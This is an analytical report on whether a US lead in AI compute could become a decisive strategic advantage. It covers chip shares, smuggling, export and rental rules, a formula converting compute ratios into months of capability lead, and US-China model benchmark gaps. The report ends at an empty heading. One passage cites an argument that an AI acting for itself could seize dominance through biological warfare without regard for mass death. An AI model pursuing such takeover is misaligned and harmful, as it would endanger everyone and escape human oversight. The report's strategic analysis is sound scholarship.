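# Whether a lead in AI compute converts into a durable decisive strategic advantage

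## What a decisive strategic advantage is and how compute might lead to one

A decisive strategic advantage (DSA) is superiority great enough for its holder to take control of the world. The philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the term in *Superintelligence* (2014), while asking whether one AI project might get far enough ahead of the rest to dictate the future. The idea has since entered US policy. Mateusz, writing for the research group Convergence Analysis, dates its current prominence to 2024. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, has recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people at most kinds of mental work.

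Compute could lead to a decisive strategic advantage because advanced AI needs enormous numbers of chips, and some companies and states have many times more than their competitors. If more chips yield better AI, and better AI yields power that nobody else can match, whoever controls the chips now could gain a lasting advantage. But if rivals copy the results and catch up, as they have with most technologies, the lead will be temporary.

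### Compute, weights and the frontier

Compute is the processing capacity of AI chips, which developers use for training, experiments and inference. In training, they run vast amounts of data through a model and adjust its internal numbers, called weights, until it performs well. Anyone with the weights and enough chips can run the model. Experiments are trial runs that developers use to find out which designs, data and settings are worth training at full size. Inference is running the finished model to do work.

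Published figures for a model's "training compute" usually cover only the final training run, which accounts for a small share of development spending. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI trends, estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, of which only about $500 million went to the final training runs of models it released. The rest went to experiments, synthetic data and basic research. Most of a leader's development spending therefore buys knowledge that can spread to competitors, and a competitor who learns what worked can skip most of the exploration and replicate the result for a fraction of the cost.

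Inference capacity does not spread in the same way, because the chips stay where they are. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* lists an October 2026 estimate that the memory shipped with AI chips through 2027 could run 33 to 171 million agents (AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves) at once on frontier models. Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy* that if AI can do most labour, the amount of inference an actor can run determines its economic power much as the size of the workforce does today. An actor with ten times as many chips as its rivals could then run ten times as many AI workers, even if the rivals' models were equally good.

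The frontier is the set of the most capable models at a given date. A capability lead is how far one actor's best model is ahead of another's, usually stated in months. If the lead is six months, the follower's best model today matches the leader's best model from six months ago. A six-month lead is a larger gap in capability when models improve faster, which is why the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo (2019) could argue in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* that a fairly short lead might be enough to gain one.

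### What makes an advantage decisive

Bostrom defines a decisive strategic advantage (DSA) as a level of "technological and other advantages" sufficient for its holder "to achieve complete world domination", whether or not the holder does so. Kokotajlo adds, in his later *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, that a faction with a DSA might be too cautious or too ethical to try, or might try and fail through bad luck. What counts as a DSA also depends on the era. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Decisive strategic advantage* points out that a technology sufficient for world domination in the year 1000 might not be sufficient now. The entry also holds that domination requires more than the ability to threaten destruction, since the dominant party may have to be safe from both present and future attacks.

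Most of what people call "winning the AI race" falls short of a decisive strategic advantage. A commercial lead, measured in revenue and users, can be brief. Alvin Graylin's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* cites 2025 usage data from the coding tool Cursor in which the most popular model changed nearly every month. Even a company that held its whole market for a decade would be subject to courts, tax authorities and police.

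A military edge is more serious but still not enough. Mateusz cites the American wars in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq, in which the stronger side failed to get the political outcome it wanted. Afghanistan and Iraq fit the argument imperfectly, because American forces removed both governments within months. But they could not settle who governed afterwards, and that is the failure relevant to world domination. Mateusz also describes advantages between parity and a DSA. The United States might become able to defeat China and its partners in a war, though with heavy losses, or it might gain a much better bargaining position but still have to compromise.

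How large an advantage suffices depends partly on what its holder is willing to do. Mateusz doubts that even a huge technological gap would let the United States impose its values at an "acceptable moral cost". Bostrom's definition contains no such limit. Kaj Sotala argues in *Decisive Strategic Advantage without a Hard Takeoff (part 1)* that where attack is easier than defence, a modest edge in one ability, such as biological warfare, might be enough for an AI that does not mind mass death, provided it can rebuild whatever it depends on. Sotala wrote about an AI acting for itself, but the reasoning also applies to human actors, who need a smaller lead the less they care about the damage.

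### Temporary and durable

An advantage is durable if rivals cannot restore the balance even when they try. A lead that persists because nobody has contested it has not been shown to be durable. By this standard, the American nuclear monopoly was temporary. It began in 1945 and ended when the Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949. Bostrom compared six Cold War technologies and found that the gap between the leader and the nearest follower ranged from about one month, for human spaceflight, to about five years, for missiles carrying several independently aimed warheads.

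A leader can escape that pattern in two ways. The first is for its lead to reinforce itself. *Decisive Economic Advantage*, Sytsma's summary of his report for the think tank RAND, distinguishes being ahead from being in a competition where the gap keeps widening, and uses its title phrase for an economic version of the widening gap. The second is for the leader to stop the followers by force or sabotage. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) describes a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top that can prevent any threat to its own supremacy. An agency with a decisive technological lead could create such an order by using its superiority to keep others from catching up, and sufficiently good surveillance might make the order permanent.

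Durable power therefore does not require a durable lead in technology. A lead of a few months might be enough if the holder used it to disable everyone else. The US nuclear monopoly is weaker evidence than it looks that all leads erode, because the United States never tried to use it to prevent a Soviet bomb. Some intellectuals at the time, including Bertrand Russell, urged the country to threaten or launch a first strike. It is uncertain whether that would have worked, since the few bombs the United States had in the first years might not have crippled a country that had recently survived the loss of much of its army and industry.

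### The chain from chips to dominance

For a lead in compute to become a durable DSA, five things have to hold.

1. The compute lead persists. Rivals fail to buy, build, rent or smuggle enough chips to close the gap during the years that matter.
2. The extra compute produces a capability lead, by a margin large enough to matter outside benchmark tables.
3. That lead survives copying and theft, including published research, departing staff, imitation of a model's outputs and stolen weights.
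4. The lead compounds, or else lasts long enough for its holder to use it.
5. Its use defeats resistance, from foreign armed forces and saboteurs and from opponents at home.

Small disagreements about the links produce large disagreements about the outcome. Suppose, for illustration, that each of the five links has an 80 percent chance of holding if the earlier ones have held. The chance that all five hold is then about 33 percent. If each link has a 50 percent chance instead, the chance that all five hold falls to about 3 percent. These calculations need care because the links affect each other. For example, a lead that compounds quickly leaves less time for theft and makes resistance easier to overcome.

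A hypothetical case shows how one weak point is enough to keep a compute lead from becoming a decisive strategic advantage. Norland has ten times as many AI chips as its rival Sudland and keeps that ratio for five years. Its models are eighteen months ahead, its laboratories keep their work secret, and its AI systems have begun to speed up its own research. Norland's generals report that they can now destroy 95 of Sudland's 100 nuclear missiles before launch. Norland's government does not send an ultimatum, because the other five could hit its cities. Despite its growing lead, Norland still cannot dictate terms to Sudland. (The 95 percent figure comes from a podcast summary by Luisa Rodriguez, which uses a first strike of that effectiveness to explain why an attempt at dominance would remain a gamble.) Norland can wait until it is able to destroy the last five missiles too, but it would have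 to maintain its lead in chips and models, its secrecy and its faster research while Sudland now knows what is coming.

### Who might hold the advantage

The links bear differently on a company, a state, an alliance, and a small group inside any of these.

A company is weak at both ends of the chain from compute to a decisive strategic advantage. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that OpenAI used around 10 to 15 percent of the world's operational AI compute at the end of 2025, but according to Epoch AI the company owned no significant amount in 2024, so it depended on renting from others. It also has no army. In a reading-group discussion of Bostrom's book, Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), the AI researcher Paul Christiano noted that a project that raised its productivity a thousandfold would still be smaller than the world's militaries. He thought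 a dominant firm was much more likely to have its assets confiscated than to plunder everyone else. The point about confiscation has held up better than the discussion's arithmetic, which assumed a budget of $1 billion. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 (but GPT-6 probably won't)* puts OpenAI's projected spending on research and development compute alone at about $9 billion for 2025.

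A state can confiscate property, restrict exports, guard laboratories and order the use of force. Kokotajlo reports that Christiano found it plausible that a major power could pull far enough ahead to win a war easily. But a state also draws the attention of other states, some of which have nuclear weapons.

Alliances appear often in the policy literature. The AI company Anthropic describes democracies as jointly holding a "substantial lead in compute" and treats model intelligence separately. Pooling chips and chip-making strengthens the first link, but it also gives more people access to secrets, and members who agree on denying chips to a rival may not agree on what to do with the lead. The Second World War offers a mixed precedent. The United States worked on the atomic bomb with Britain and Canada but hid it from the Soviet Union, which was also an ally.

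A small group, by contrast, can take over a lead that its institution has already built. Similarly, in his reply to Christiano, Kokotajlo imagines a corporation capturing the US government through technologically enhanced lobbying, activism "and maybe some skullduggery", rather than fighting it. For a faction inside a company or a state, foreign competitors matter less at first than the colleagues, boards, courts and soldiers who might refuse to cooperate. Grace, however, argued that even if the United States could have dominated the world with the bomb, any small group within the Manhattan Project would have struggled to do so.

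### Erosion or entrenchment

People who expect a lead in AI to erode point to earlier technologies. Sytsma notes that Britain's monopoly in machinery and America's dominance in semiconductors both gave way to diffusion, imitation and diminishing returns, but does not think the pattern must continue. Graylin applies the pattern to AI, arguing that development is continuous, with no finish line, and that competitors can and will replicate it. He puts the gap between American and Chinese frontier models at two to three months in 2026, down from an earlier 12 to 14 months, even though the US tightened its controls on chip exports. On this view, as good models become cheap and plentiful, the advantage passes to whoever uses them most widely.

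Those who expect a lead in AI to last reply that AI, unlike earlier technologies, can help invent its own successors. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, predicts in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of his *Situational Awareness*, that superintelligence will bring a military advantage "perhaps comparable only with nuclear weapons". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, is more guarded in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (January 2025; quoted in 404 Media's *Anthropic CEO Says Limiting China's Access to AI Chips Is Existentially Important*). He says it is unclear whether a world in which only the United States and its allies had the best models would last, but he sees at least a possibility that "a temporary lead could be parlayed into a durable advantage", because AI systems can eventually help make smarter ones. Bostrom gives another reason to doubt that imitators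 always catch up. A laggard in technology may be unable to absorb the newest advances, much as a cyclist who drops too far back loses the shelter of the leader's slipstream.

Graylin says the most vocal believers in a DSA are AI laboratories and their investors, who gain from lighter regulation and public money. Those incentives are a fair reason to check their claims, but they do not refute them. His figures show how quickly rivals have matched the models released so far, but we cannot tell from them what would happen once AI does most of the research. People who expect a lead to become entrenched at that stage rely on an argument about feedback, with no historical example to support it.

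## How large the compute lead is and what could close it

Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that about 72 percent of the world's new AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China. The estimate combines customs records with data on domestic production, so it includes the chips China makes for itself. Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week*, a column in an investment newsletter, breaks the estimate down by year. The US share was 60 to 63 percent annually from 2022 to 2024, about 72 percent in 2025 and 78 percent in the first half of 2026. China received 18 percent of the chips but less than 10 percent of the computing power, because its chips were weaker on average.

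Smuggling can make customs records badly wrong. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Epoch AI considers the mismatch consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips.

### Why the published ratios differ

Epoch AI's estimates of compute shares imply a US lead of about 7 to 1 over China. Dan Wang uses the same ratio in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*. Other writers give 5, 10, 16 or 50 to 1, mostly because they count different things.

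The lowest and oldest ratio is fivefold. Tao (2025), in *China's AI compute centers*, derived it from earlier Epoch AI shares of about 70 and 15 percent. Tao also cites a RAND estimate of up to tenfold, which covers only high-performance clusters (large groups of advanced chips wired together).

The 16-to-1 figure comes from the Institute for Progress, a US think tank. Heffernan's *United States vs China* (2026) describes it as a ratio of training compute, while 80,000 Hours, a careers advice nonprofit, applies it to AI computing power in general. If Heffernan is right, the figure is compatible with 7 to 1, since a country can own many chips of little use for training large models. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* made this point about Huawei, China's leading AI chip designer. Huawei's 2025 output was split among many developers and had a high defect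 rate, which made large training runs difficult.

The 50-to-1 figure, also from 80,000 Hours, compares how much computing power the two countries produce. China has far more compute than that ratio implies because it also uses many American chips. According to 80,000 Hours, American chips will supply about two-thirds of Chinese AI computing power by the end of 2027.

A chip's location does not show who uses it, as *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) notes. The Chinese company ByteDance runs a cluster of Nvidia's best chips in Norway, and Tencent rents chips from the American company Oracle. ChinaTalk tried to include such arrangements in *How Much Compute Does China Have?* by adding up the chips that China had bought legally, smuggled, produced or rented abroad. The total was about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, a unit that counts each chip as the number of Nvidia H100s with the same peak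 speed. A separate estimate, based on how much compute Chinese models need, gave nearly the same total. But ChinaTalk claims accuracy only to within a factor of ten. If China's total were off by even a factor of two, a 7-to-1 lead over China could be as small as 3.5 to 1 or as large as 14 to 1.

Peak speed also leaves out memory and the connections between chips, which matter a great deal for inference. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw compute grew 2.6-fold. The newest chips go mostly to American companies, so the usual ratios probably understate America's lead in how many AI agents it could run.

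A single American company may have nearly as much compute as all of China. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* estimates that OpenAI had about 1.7 million H100-equivalents in 2025, and Epoch AI's smuggling estimates imply about 2 million for all of China at the end of that year. A lead over another American company can disappear quickly, because a rival with enough money can rent or buy the same chips. OpenAI itself had only about 103,000 H100-equivalents in 2023. A Chinese company with the same money would face export controls.

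### Smuggled, licensed and rented chips

Smuggling has helped China considerably but has not come close to closing the gap. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a median of 660,000. Indictments and press investigations account for nearly 300,000 of these, and the rest is an estimate of undetected smuggling. The median would be about a third of China's compute but only 3 percent of the world's.

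Enforcement appears to work on at least some routes. After the United States threatened to restrict AI chip shipments to Malaysia, the Malaysian government began requiring export permits. Chinese imports of servers from Malaysia and Singapore then fell by about 80 percent, according to 80,000 Hours, though some of the trade may have moved elsewhere.

Licensed sales of American chips could narrow the gap faster, but Beijing has resisted them. In January 2026 the US government approved sales to China of the H200, one of Nvidia's top chips. Beijing told its AI companies to hold off, to protect its own chip industry. The companies instead bought more than a million Nvidia graphics cards, which are meant for gaming and design and fall just under the US export limits.

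If Beijing changed its mind, the effect on the ratio would depend partly on whether the chips would otherwise have gone to American buyers. The Institute for Progress counts a sale to China as a diversion if it delays American orders or uses factory capacity that could have made comparable or better chips for American customers. It found only weak public evidence that selling existing H200 stock at current prices would cause either. Such sales would therefore add to China's compute without taking much from the United States.

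The largest channel is rental. Until autumn 2026, US rules stopped Nvidia from selling its best chips to Chinese companies but did not stop those companies from renting the same chips abroad. In 2025, four Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia with suitcases full of hard drives containing training data, which could have taken months to send over the internet. They had rented about 300 servers there and planned to fly home with the finished model. Institute for Progress figures, reported in Singh's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips after Nvidia row*, suggest that remote access could make up a quarter of China's AI compute by the end of 2026 and a third by the end of 2027.

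### The rental rule of November 2026

The US Commerce Department restricted this channel with a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if they know that the centre gives a Chinese-headquartered company access to more than a set amount of computing power. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts the threshold at about 750 H100 or H200 chips. The Malaysian project would have been about three times the threshold, assuming the usual eight chips per server.

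The rule is hard to avoid by splitting up an order or using a middleman. The threshold applies across linked data centres, and The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that it also covers access through intermediaries and chips already installed. If a data centre refuses to give information about its customers, the law presumes that the supplier knew about the prohibited use, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). The rule also requires licences for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the recipient is headquartered in the US and reports monthly.

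How much compute China loses will depend on how many licences the department grants. Some operators that already serve Chinese companies must get permission by 17 February 2027 to continue, and the department will review requests case by case, as VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) reports. The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose what social media users see.

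Two Chinese developers reportedly already expect delays. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, which cites unnamed sources, reports that Zhipu planned to release its flagship model GLM-5.5 in November but missed the date. The new rental rule could push the release into the first quarter of 2027 or later. But one source attributed part of the existing delay to American safeguards against distillation, the practice of training one model on another's outputs.

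Moonshot, which trains on rented chips and prefers overseas providers, expects to take a year or more between major releases, up from six months, if it loses all overseas access. Its next flagship, Kimi K4, could slip to around mid-2027. It released K2 in July 2025, K2.5 in January 2026 and K3 in July 2026. K4 would then come about a year after K3, the same gap as between K2 and K3, so the main loss might be an intermediate version like K2.5. Moonshot is also looking for capacity in Europe and plans to ask Chinese chipmakers about using their processors.

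Such a switch could reduce the effect of the controls in the long run. Zhang Yi, founder of the research firm iiMedia, expects severe pressure on Chinese developers in the short term but told AFP that the restrictions could be "an accelerator" for domestic chips (The Straits Times, *US chip restrictions cast shadow over Chinese AI labs*). Chinese developers would become more loyal customers of Huawei, but it would still have to make enough chips.

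### Chinese chips and Chinese electricity

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4 percent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. Huawei plans large improvements, but Nvidia is growing too, so without foreign memory chips Huawei's output could fall to around 1 percent of Nvidia's by 2028.

China has trouble making both the processors and their memory. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the most advanced machines for printing chips, and it cannot sell them to China. Chinese factories use older equipment and have to discard most of what they make. Heffernan's *Sanctions are splitting the AI chip market in two* cites an estimate that only 26 percent of the chips SMIC, China's main contract chipmaker, makes on its 7-nanometre process are usable, compared with 90 percent for Taiwan's TSMC. At those rates, SMIC has to print about three and a half times as many chips as TSMC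 to get the same number of working ones.

The memory shortage may be harder to get around. AI chips need high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the processor quickly, and the US has banned its sale to China since December 2024. According to 80,000 Hours, only about 16 percent of Huawei's 2026 AI chips use Chinese-made memory, while the rest depend on stockpiles, smuggling or slower substitutes. The Chinese manufacturer CXMT has begun small-scale production of an advanced type, so the shortage could ease.

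Huawei partly makes up for weak chips by linking more of them together, which uses much more electricity. China can supply it. Wang reports that the country has added nearly 2,000 gigawatts of generating capacity since 2020, against roughly 200 in the United States. Heffernan concludes that energy will decide the contest, but also estimates that everything Huawei has produced since 2025 will take up at most about a tenth of China's data centre capacity at the end of 2026. More electricity would not help much if China has too few chips to use it. Zilan Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research organisation GovAI, makes the same objection and adds that industry uses almost two-thirds of China's electricity.

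A shortage of electricity in the United States could still narrow the gap. Heffernan cites a Morgan Stanley estimate that American data centres will have about 49 gigawatts less power than they need by 2028. If American companies cannot power all the chips they buy, their share of delivered chips will overstate their share of usable compute.

### What could widen the gap

The leading American developers have far more revenue than their Chinese rivals to spend on buying or renting chips. Epoch AI estimates that China's six leading AI companies make about 10 percent as much AI revenue as OpenAI and Anthropic combined. Heffernan cites Goldman Sachs projections that five of the largest American technology companies will invest $764 billion in 2026, compared with about $102 billion for China's major ones.

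That is a ratio of about 7.5 to 1, but it may not be growing. By some estimates, Chinese investment is growing more than 80 percent a year, compared with about 76 percent for the American companies. The American share of new compute has risen anyway, which suggests that access to good chips has mattered more than willingness to spend. Export controls reduce the computing power that each dollar of Chinese investment buys, and tighter enforcement would reduce it further.

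If the United States kept receiving 78 percent of new compute, its share of the world's total would approach 78 percent. New compute quickly outweighs the existing stock because the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has been growing about 2.5-fold per year.

### How long the gap might last

Most of the forecasts run to 2028 or 2030 and point to a continuing American lead. According to Heffernan, Epoch AI forecasts that Huawei will remain three to four years behind Nvidia until at least 2030. Wang expects Chinese chips to take at least another decade to come close to competing with the leading American ones. But these forecasts are about Chinese manufacturing, and China gets much of its compute from elsewhere.

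Forecasts of the overall ratio become less reliable after two or three years because chip sales are growing so quickly. If sales keep growing 2.5-fold a year, chips sold to date will make up about 16 percent of the total in two years and about 6 percent in three. A country's existing chips will then matter very little compared with its access to new ones.

That access depends on political decisions, which are hard to predict. The Biden administration published a worldwide system of chip controls in January 2025, but the US government never enforced it and formally repealed it in November 2026. It also approved H200 sales to China ten months before it restricted Chinese rentals of compute abroad. Anthropic, which argues for tighter controls, describes one scenario for 2028 in which the United States has defended its compute lead and another in which it has not.

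The outlook is uncertain for technical as well as political reasons. Huawei's projected 1 percent share in 2028 assumes it cannot get foreign memory, and a new supplier or a successful smuggling route would raise the figure. An early test will be whether Chinese systems can sustain long training runs at close to the performance of leading Western developers' systems. Paul Triolo, a partner at the consulting firm DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, told VOA that 2027 would be "a critical year" for finding out.

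## How a ratio of compute becomes months of capability lead

Each further step in capability takes a multiple of the compute that the previous step took, as ChinaTalk points out. A developer's lead therefore grows more slowly than its compute advantage, and even 16 times a rival's compute gives a lead of months rather than decades. The length of that lead depends on how fast the follower's compute and methods are improving.

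### Deriving the lead

Comparing capability with compute requires a single scale for capability. Epoch AI's Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) provides one by combining scores from many benchmarks, the standard tests for AI models. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* by the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026) explains that each benchmark has a difficulty, which is the capability a model needs to score 50 percent, and a slope, which describes how sharply scores rise around that point. A statistical procedure then finds the capability value for each model that best predicts all of its scores, so models can be placed on the same scale even if they were tested on different benchmarks.

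Progress on this scale is close to linear over time. scaling01 estimates OpenAI's pace at 14.3 points a year. Meanwhile, effective compute (raw compute times the efficiency of the algorithms and data that use it) has grown by multiples. We would expect this pattern if capability rises with the logarithm of effective compute, so that each tenfold increase adds about the same number of points.

Suppose a leader has R times as much effective compute as a follower, and both multiply their effective compute by G each year. The follower will match the leader's present model once its own effective compute has grown R-fold. In L years it grows by a factor of G^L. Setting G^L equal to R and taking logarithms gives the lead in years:

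L = ln R / ln G

The formula for the lead in months works whatever the shape of the curve relating capability to compute, as long as equal effective compute gives equal capability. The gap in capability points, however, stays the same from year to year only if capability grows logarithmically with compute, so that each doubling of compute adds the same number of points.

Suppose that raw compute grows fivefold a year and efficiency threefold, so that G is 15. With a 16-fold ratio, the lead is 2.77 divided by 2.71, or 1.02 years (about 12 months). With a sevenfold ratio, it is about 9 months. The rate of efficiency growth is disputed, so the table also covers the case where efficiency grows sixfold a year and G is 30.

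| Compute ratio (R) | Lead if G = 15 | Lead if G = 30 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.1 months | 2.4 months |
| 5 | 7.1 months | 5.7 months |
| 7 | 8.6 months | 6.9 months |
| 10 | 10.2 months | 8.1 months |
| 16 | 12.3 months | 9.8 months |
| 50 | 17.3 months | 13.8 months |

Doubling the lead in months requires squaring the compute ratio. A leader that is 12 months ahead with 16 times the compute would need 256 times the compute to be two years ahead. For the same reason, errors in counting chips change the predicted lead fairly little. If the 7-to-1 estimate for the United States and China were off by a factor of two either way, the predicted lead at G = 15 would be between 5.5 and 12 months.

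A constant ratio of compute gives a constant lead, however many chips both sides add. In *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Epoch AI tentatively explains the steady gap between American and Chinese models by guessing that the overall ratio of compute has not changed much. The evidence is thin, because Epoch AI has little data on total compute budgets, and the gap in training compute has grown somewhat.

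If progress speeds up from G = 15 to G = 30, a 16-fold lead in effective compute amounts to 10 months instead of 12, even though the ratio hasn't changed. The lead in months can therefore shrink without a rival catching up.

Other published conversions give longer leads. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* equates a tenfold compute advantage with one to two years. By the formula, that would require effective compute to grow only 3 to 10 times a year.

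### Where the assumptions could fail

The formula assumes that both sides use equally efficient methods at any given date. If the follower learns the leader's methods late, the lead is longer. For example, if efficiency improves threefold a year and the follower's methods are six months behind, the leader gets about 1.7 times as much out of each chip. This turns a 16-fold ratio of raw compute into an effective ratio of almost 28, and a 12-month lead into one of nearly 15 months. Copying can shorten the lead if it gives the follower capabilities that it would otherwise need compute to develop.

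Efficiency can vary so much that the ratio of two models' raw training compute poorly predicts the gap in their capabilities. Epoch AI speculatively estimates that xAI used about 120 times as much compute to train Grok 4, released in July 2025, as Moonshot used for Kimi K2 Thinking, released that November. If OpenAI's gain of 14.3 points a year came from 15-fold growth in effective compute, a 120-fold advantage should produce a lead of about 25 points. Grok 4 led by only 2.4 points. Epoch AI thinks Grok 4 was probably inefficient for its size, so this pair is an extreme case.

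Compute may also grow more slowly than the worked example assumes. Epoch AI found that the world's total AI compute grew 2.6-fold a year, about half the assumed rate. Training runs can grow faster than the stock of chips while developers devote a rising share of their chips to each run, but that share cannot rise forever. If raw compute grew 2.6-fold a year and efficiency threefold, a 7-to-1 ratio would give a lead of about 11 months instead of 9, and a 16-to-1 ratio would give about 16 months.

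National compute totals can give the formula the wrong ratio, because companies train models and each company has only part of its country's chips. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* explains why the group, which wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, credited the United States with five times China's compute but forecast a lead of only three to six months. In the scenario, China pools most of its chips in one project with 10 percent of the world's compute, while the leading American company has 15 to 20 percent. The relevant ratio is then between 1.5 and 2, not 5. At G = 15, that ratio gives a lead of two to three months, slightly less than the group's forecast.

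Current estimates suggest that concentration favours the Americans instead. The United States has about seven times China's compute. The Institute for Progress gives a 16-fold figure, which ChinaTalk says compares the top American laboratories with the Chinese ones, including the chips that Chinese laboratories rent abroad. If that is correct, 16 is the better number to put into the formula. Neither figure is exactly a ratio of training compute, because developers may divide their chips differently between training, experiments and serving customers.

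### How far behind the followers are

Chinese models have trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, according to Epoch AI. The gap has ranged from 4 to 14 months, and every frontier model in that time has been American. More recent estimates are close to the average. In December 2026 ChinaTalk put the gap at six to seven months, relying largely on Epoch AI's work, and 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* gave six and a half. An Economist article from October, which appears in the Hindustan Times as *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*, reported three to six months.

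Open-weight models, which anyone can download, have usually been closer to the frontier on general tests. In October 2025 Epoch AI found that they lagged by an average of three months on the ECI, and it found a four-month lag for the first months of 2026. These figures don't measure China's lag alone, since OpenAI has released open-weight models and Alibaba has kept some of its own closed.

On some specific skills, open models are further behind. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports a lag of about seven months on a test of reasoning about photos of partly built IKEA furniture (September 2026 entry) and six to seven months on a version of the ECI for cyber skills (October 2026 entry). The best open model on the cyber index was Zhipu's GLM-5.3.

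The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reports in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that the best open models of mid-2026 were four to seven months behind the frontier in cyber skills, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. In its own tests, AISI gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, such as finding and exploiting a flaw in a program. GLM-5.2, an open model released in June 2026, performed about as well on these tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released four months earlier.

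AISI also had the models attack simulated computer networks, a longer test of whether they could plan and carry out a whole operation on their own. One network required 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was released nearly seven months earlier. The Chinese model DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and was not at the cyber frontier even at release. AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence because it ran fewer of these tests, but they suggest that open models lag more on long tasks than on short ones.

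Developers' claims of parity have not held up well in tests of cyber skills. Moonshot said its open-weight Kimi K3, released in July 2026, was comparable to the best American models. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*, Chris McGuire cites a joint assessment by the American and British governments that put K3 about six months behind in cyber skills. The joint tests included 41 real vulnerabilities in the code that runs web pages in Google's Chrome browser. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that K3 outperformed GLM-5.2 but could not complete the hardest levels of the exploit test.

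The gap may have widened at the end of 2026. In late November, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a popular ranking of AI models, while the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47. Artificial Analysis had recently changed its method, which lowered Chinese models' relative standing, so part of the difference may not be new. The article also suggests that the gap could reach nine months if American companies succeed in stopping distillation.

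### What biases the measurements

Most of these comparisons date a model from its public release, which leaves out the time when only its developer could use it. Anthropic's employees had access to Claude Mythos Preview by 24 February 2026, six weeks before its launch on 7 April, though possibly in an earlier version. ChinaTalk argues that American companies often keep their best models to themselves for months while Chinese companies tend to rush theirs out, and so adds two months to the American lead. Adding time seems reasonable, but the two-month figure is a personal estimate.

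Developers can also train their models to do well on popular tests. When Moonshot launched K3, it published results for 35 benchmarks, and K3 beat OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 of them. scaling01 notes that 24 of the 35 tested vision or the ability to act as an agent, and none tested cyber skills or handling very long documents. K3 scored below a seven-month-old OpenAI model on FrontierMath, a set of very difficult math problems that Moonshot had left out of its published results.

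Private benchmarks reduce this problem because developers cannot prepare for questions they have not seen. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, finds that public benchmarks understate the gap between open and closed models by almost a factor of two. If so, a four-month lag on public tests could mean an actual lag of nearly eight months. But private tests may underestimate Chinese models. To keep their questions secret, testers often run these models through outside hosting companies, which may not run them as well as their developers do. AISI also says it probably underestimated open models slightly, because it did not try to get the best possible performance out of them.

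Even without deliberate tuning, the measured lag depends heavily on the choice of index. scaling01 calculated that K3 was 1.2 to 1.6 months behind on the Artificial Analysis index but 4.4 to 5.3 months behind on the ECI. More than half of the Artificial Analysis index came from agent tasks and short coding problems, at which K3 was especially good. The ECI figure is uncertain because scaling01 calculated K3's score from early results.

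Benchmark scores also leave out how much a model costs to run. scaling01 thinks this makes Chinese models look closer than they are, because they need more computation to reach the same answer. AISI's prices are evidence against this. An attempt at a simulated network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. But advertised prices may reflect thinner profit margins as well as lower costs, so they do not show how many copies of a model a given stock of chips could run.

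Sparse releases are another source of error. K3's ECI score fell between those of two OpenAI models, GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4 Pro, and its estimated lag ranges from 4.4 to 5.3 months depending on which of them it is compared with. A follower's lag also grows each day until it releases a better model, then drops suddenly. In Epoch AI's data, a version of Alibaba's Qwen3 scored 145.3 in July 2025, and DeepSeek-V3.2 scored slightly less in December. During the same months, the top American score rose from Grok 4's 147.4 to Gemini 3 Pro's 154.0. A measurement in July would therefore have shown a much smaller gap than one in late December.

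The scores are imprecise too. Epoch AI's uncertainty range for DeepSeek-V3.2 runs from 141.0 to 147.2, a gap equal to more than five months of progress at OpenAI's pace. So an average over several years is more informative than any single launch.

### Looking backward and looking forward

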